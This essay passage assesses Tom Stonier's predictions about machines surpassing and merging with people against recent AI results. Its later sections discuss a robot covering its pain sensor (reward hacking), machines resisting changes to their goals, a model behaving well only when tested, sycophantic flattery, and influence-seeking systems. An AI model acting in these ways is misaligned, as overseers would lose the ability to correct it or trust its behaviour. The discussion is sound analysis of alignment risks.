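Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test in this form with students and people recruited online. Each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. The programs were GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that turns a user's statements into questions and that Stonier had also covered. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy young person who used slang, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. They were right only 27% of the time, far below Turing's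 70%. With the same instructions, LLaMa-3.1 was taken for the human 56% of the time, not significantly different from chance. The figures were 23% for ELIZA and 21% for GPT-4o, which was not given the persona.

The persona instructions made a large difference, since GPT-4.5 scored only 36% without them. The conversations were also short, at five minutes, and nearly a quarter of the judges' verdicts on ELIZA were wrong. These programs still passed the test Turing described, but that test is a poor measure of Stonier's forecast because a machine passes by seeming like an ordinary person. A program that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers would reveal that it was a machine.

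### Where machines are ahead now

Stonier gave mathematics as an example of a field in which machines had surpassed people, and machines now do far more in it than calculate. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude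 far outpaced me near the finish line".

This also answers a possible objection from Stonier's theory, that if human intelligence is collective, a machine that outdoes one person may still be behind the whole community of mathematicians. That community had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years without proving it. The machine learned from the community's writings and a mathematician guided it, so the achievement was shared, but the AI contributed something that generations of mathematicians working together had not managed.

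AI has also improved quickly at unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

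Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Chess, proofs and puzzles have checkable answers, but problems in the economy and human relations, which Stonier also expected computers to master, mostly don't. A government may wait ten years to learn whether advice on taxation was good, and even then the result will depend on many other things. Training a large network, like training the neuron that controls the boiler, requires some way to tell which of its answers were wrong. Without one, it is harder to train a machine to give better advice than people do, or to show that it already does.

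## What Stonier expected to become of people

By 1984 Stonier considered it settled that machines would surpass people, and he wrote that the real question was how the two would relate. He was hopeful about this and expected people to change along with their machines and eventually merge with them. By 1992 he was pleading for "loving computers".

### The case for going on

Stonier thought many readers would be horrified by the idea that humanity had begun to evolve beyond humanity. He called the reaction natural and saw no reason to hurry, but thought it would be just as mistaken not to go forward. In his view, technology had always been both a threat and a blessing, as fire was, yet people had never turned back and the human condition had steadily improved. He closed the essay with a passage from Christopher Evans, whose book *The Mighty Micro* (1979) introduced many British readers to the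 computer revolution, and added only "Amen." The moral Evans drew from *Things to Come*, a 1936 film based on a book by H. G. Wells, was that once we have taken the first step toward knowledge, we must take all the others, and that the alternative is "to live with the insects in the dust".

This isn't a good argument. People have turned back from dangerous technologies several times. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons. Stonier, who had made his name by describing what a nuclear bomb would do to Manhattan, must have known this. A country without thinking machines could keep its other inventions, so it wouldn't have to live with the insects. The long record of improvement comes entirely from tools that could not outwit their owners, so it is weak evidence about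 a tool that could.

In the essay, Stonier foresaw conflict only between people. He wrote that children raised with computers would "survive, prosper, and in due course dominate" everyone who did without the new technology, just as skilled users of technology always had. He offered this as a prediction, not a warning, which is surprising in someone who had moved to Britain to teach peace studies. He may have thought that domination need not involve violence. Goodman mentions a last book, *No More War: The Hidden Evolution to Peace*, due to appear the year after Stonier's death. Stonier didn't conclude that machines would dominate people, though we should expect them to if those who handle information better come to dominate the rest and machines will one day handle it better than anyone.

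### Changing into something else

In the preamble to *Beyond Information*, Stonier predicted that the human species would progress into a form we would not now recognise as human. He quoted a popular 1985 guide to AI by Richard Forsyth and Chris Naylor, who thought humanity had opened two Pandora's boxes, genetic engineering and knowledge engineering (the building of expert systems), and guessed that these contained "the seeds of our successors". Vinge traces the idea to the 1950s, when John von Neumann spoke of a point in history beyond which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue".

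Stonier put two different ideas in the same paragraph, that people would progress into something else and that they would have a successor, without choosing between them. In the first case, people gradually alter themselves until their great-grandchildren seem strange to us, and the species changes without anyone losing anything by force. In the second, machines take over what people used to do, as cars took over from horses, and people may simply be left out.

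Goodman reports that Stonier eventually concluded that computers were contributing to a biological change in human beings. There is no sign of such a change so far, though genetic engineers have come closer to causing one. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

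*Beyond Information* also has several sections on merging with machines. The one on individual people covers pocket computers, including the Dynabook, a notebook-sized computer for children that Alan Kay designed in the early 1970s. The index then lists emotional attachment, followed by "alter ego computers", death and immortality. Stonier seems to have imagined a computer that people would carry everywhere and grow fond of, and that would know its owner well enough to stand in for them after death. The first part of this came true with the smartphone. Companies now also sell chatbots that use dead people's messages and recordings to imitate them. These may comfort the family, but they do nothing for the person who died.

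A more literal merger would connect the computer to the brain. Card and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, implanted 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who could no longer speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease. When he tried to speak, a computer turned the signals into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. It got 97.5% of his words right, at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 160 in normal speech. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, makes an implant with 1,024 electrodes, or roughly one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. Twelve people had one by September 2025. Such devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and nobody has yet become more intelligent by using one.

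### The global brain

Stonier also expected people to merge as a group. In *Information Technology, Collective Intelligence and the Evolution of Human Societies*, Stonier (1992) compared two discoveries in physics to show how collective human intelligence had become. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays alone in the 1890s and was the sole author of the first publication. In the 1980s, physicists at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, discovered the W boson, one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. Their report had 135 authors from fourteen institutions, and thousands of other people supplied the engineering, administration and money.

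That chapter ends with the "emerging global brain", the idea that networked people and computers come to work as one thinking system. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* says this system makes decisions, solves problems and discovers new ideas without any person, organisation or machine controlling it. P2P Foundation's *Global Brain* traces the idea to Wells, who wanted a "world brain" of knowledge open to everyone, and to the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. It suggests that the first people to link the idea to the Internet may have been writers from 1995 onward. Stonier was at least very close to making that link three years earlier. The index to *Beyond Information* has entries for the global nervous system and for ARPANET, the Internet's forerunner, on neighbouring pages.

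This prediction has held up quite well, since billions of people now use the Internet to work out problems together. However, a few companies run the most capable AI models and decide who may use them, which doesn't fit the picture of a brain that nobody controls. A lack of control would not be reassuring either, because a system that nobody controls can produce results that nobody in it wants, as a traffic jam does.

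Stonier next discussed self-replicating robot factories, which, unlike a global brain, would not need people. The index places the moon and space exploration in that section. In 1980 a NASA study had designed a factory for the moon, in which a 100-ton "seed" of robots and machine tools would dig up lunar soil and build a copy of itself in about a year. If anyone built such a factory, people would lose their main means of controlling machines.

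### Loving computers

Stonier predicted the merger and the global brain, but he recommended that computers be loving, in a section headed "A Plea for Loving Computers". Others had been asking for some time what would keep a very intelligent machine on our side. In 1965, I. J. Good described the ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought this hopeless, because such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. The cognitive scientist Longuet-Higgins (1988), in *Mental Processes*, asked whether we were about to be displaced by a machine "contemptuously indifferent to human fate", or whether this was just the product of an inflamed imagination.

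Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, warned in 1989 that "artilects", or artificial intellects, might replace human beings as the dominant species, and that engineers might be able to build one within a generation or two. He considered an artilect more worrying than an atomic bomb in one respect, because a bomb has no intelligence and people decide what it does.

Stonier's views were much closer to those of the philosopher Margaret Boden, whose paper "Artificial Intelligence: Cannibal or Missionary?" he cited in his 1988 article on the long-term future of the human species. Her title alludes to a river-crossing puzzle popular with early AI researchers. Boden had argued since the 1970s that AI need not make people think less of themselves, because it helps explain how a physical system can have purposes and a view of the world. Stonier shared her optimism and also wanted to change the machine.

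Stonier proposed giving machines a limbic system, which in people is a group of brain structures associated with emotion and motivation. The next section, on machine pain, is the longest in the chapter at about seven pages. Pain is useful because it combines information with a motive. A thermometer can show that a stove is at 200 degrees, but we pull our hand away because it hurts. A neural network can learn from a similar signal if every painful result weakens the connections that led to it.

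Suppose a household robot earns 2 points for bringing the tea quickly and 0.5 for bringing it slowly. The quick route goes through the playroom, where there is a one-in-ten chance of knocking over a child. If a collision subtracts 10 points as pain, the quick route averages 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1 point, so the robot takes it and sometimes knocks over the child. If we raise the pain to 30 points, the quick route averages 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1 point, so the robot takes the slow route.

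The method works unless the robot discovers that it can cover its collision sensor. The quick route is then worth the full 2 points no matter how many children the robot hits, because it has learned to avoid pain and cares about the child only as a cause of pain.

Animals can go wrong in the same way. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send an electric current into certain parts of their brains. In later experiments some rats pressed it thousands of times an hour, and some starved because they preferred the current to food. Stonier discussed these "pleasure centres" in his section on the limbic system. His next section describes Oscar, an imaginary robot invented by the American philosopher John Pollock. A simple Oscar avoids whatever sets off its pain sensors. A more advanced one can also observe its own sensors, so it can learn to ignore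 a faulty one. This makes the robot more intelligent, but the same ability could let it get rid of pain it was supposed to feel.

Another possibility was to build rules into the machine, and Stonier discussed the best-known example, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Asimov based most of his plots on ways the laws fail. In "Liar!" (1941), a robot that can read minds learns that the truth hurts people's feelings. Because the first law forbids it to hurt anyone, it tells people what they want to hear, and they end up much worse off.

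Stonier placed a section on lying computers just before his plea for loving ones, and the two problems are related. A machine trained to please us will sometimes do so by lying, and we may not notice because we like the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter its users and agree with almost anything they wrote. The company had trained it partly on whether users liked its answers.

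### People who love computers

Making a machine seem loving is easier than making it care. MIT Technology Review's *Thinking About Emotional Machines*, a review of Rosalind Picard's book on computers and emotion, raises the question of whether a computer could be programmed to show "genuine empathy toward me". People often respond to computers as if this had already been done. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

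*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) studied this attachment in an experiment with 981 adults, who used ChatGPT every day for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. The voices seemed to help a little at first compared with text, but that advantage disappeared among the heaviest users.

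The study did not control how long people talked, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. It also had no group without a chatbot. Still, Stonier was right to expect emotional attachment, and it has happened with machines that probably feel nothing in return. The attachment is real for the user whether or not the machine feels anything, but the safety of people in general depends on what the machine will do when its interests and ours differ.

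### Would a caring machine go on caring?

If somebody builds a machine that cares about people, there is good reason to think it would want to keep caring about them. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine will usually protect its goals, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve what it wants now. Similarly, a parent who loves a child would refuse a pill that took away the love, even if the pill would make the parent's life happier. A caring machine could become far more intelligent and still refuse to have its goals changed.

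But the same argument applies to a machine whose goals are slightly wrong. If the tea robot avoids pain instead of protecting children, it too will resist being changed, and greater intelligence will help it find the sensor. The goals therefore need to be right early, while the machine is still weak enough for people to correct.

Stonier expected computers to design their successors, so each generation would have to pass its concern for people on to the next. If each generation has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that the concern survives falls to one half after 69 generations. That would take 69 years with a new generation every year, but less than six with one every month. Intelligent machines might learn to fail less often. But they would also have to notice when they had failed, and a machine that no longer cared about people would have no reason to tell us.

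Geoffrey Hinton, who helped make backpropagation practical, made a proposal much like Stonier's, though he was far gloomier about AI to begin with. The University of Oxford's *We Might Be Doomed, But It's Not a New Idea* reports that he warned in a lecture there in February 2024 that superintelligent machines might take over, particularly by manipulating people to gain power. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton suggested giving AI "maternal instincts". He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

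The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed, saying that AI should preserve human dignity and people's power to decide for themselves. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with part of the idea but wanted engineers to hard-wire it, so that machines could act only on goals that people set, within fixed limits. Li's objection seems to me more serious, because a mother overrules her baby many times a day to look after it but expects it to grow up, and we would never outgrow a superintelligent mother. *Born Supremacy* (Jones, 2026), the fourth in a series of public lectures at Gresham College in London, mentions the possibility that the conveniences of AI will gradually domesticate us. Owners who love their pets still decide whether they may breed, so being cared for would not guarantee us the power to decide for ourselves.

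The mother also cares about her baby partly because natural selection favoured mothers who did. Machines have no such history with us, so their concern would have to come from training. But training could teach a model what is harmful without making it care. Suppose a company trains a model to sell insurance and rewards it for every sale. If we ask the model whether it is wrong to frighten an old man into buying a policy he doesn't need, it will probably say yes, because it was trained on a great deal of what people write about right and wrong. When it talks to the old man, it may frighten him anyway, because frightening people earned it rewards during training.

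The company could test the model on invented customers before letting it talk to real ones. But a model that could tell the difference might behave well only in the tests.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, described a larger version of this problem in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He argued that training produces whatever we can measure, which may not be what we want. For example, law enforcement might reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them, much as the tea robot covered its sensor. He also feared that some systems would come to seek influence and would behave well in training only to gain it. Stonier proposed using something like pleasure and pain to make machines love us. Modern training already relies on similar signals, and Christiano fears the behavior they could produce.
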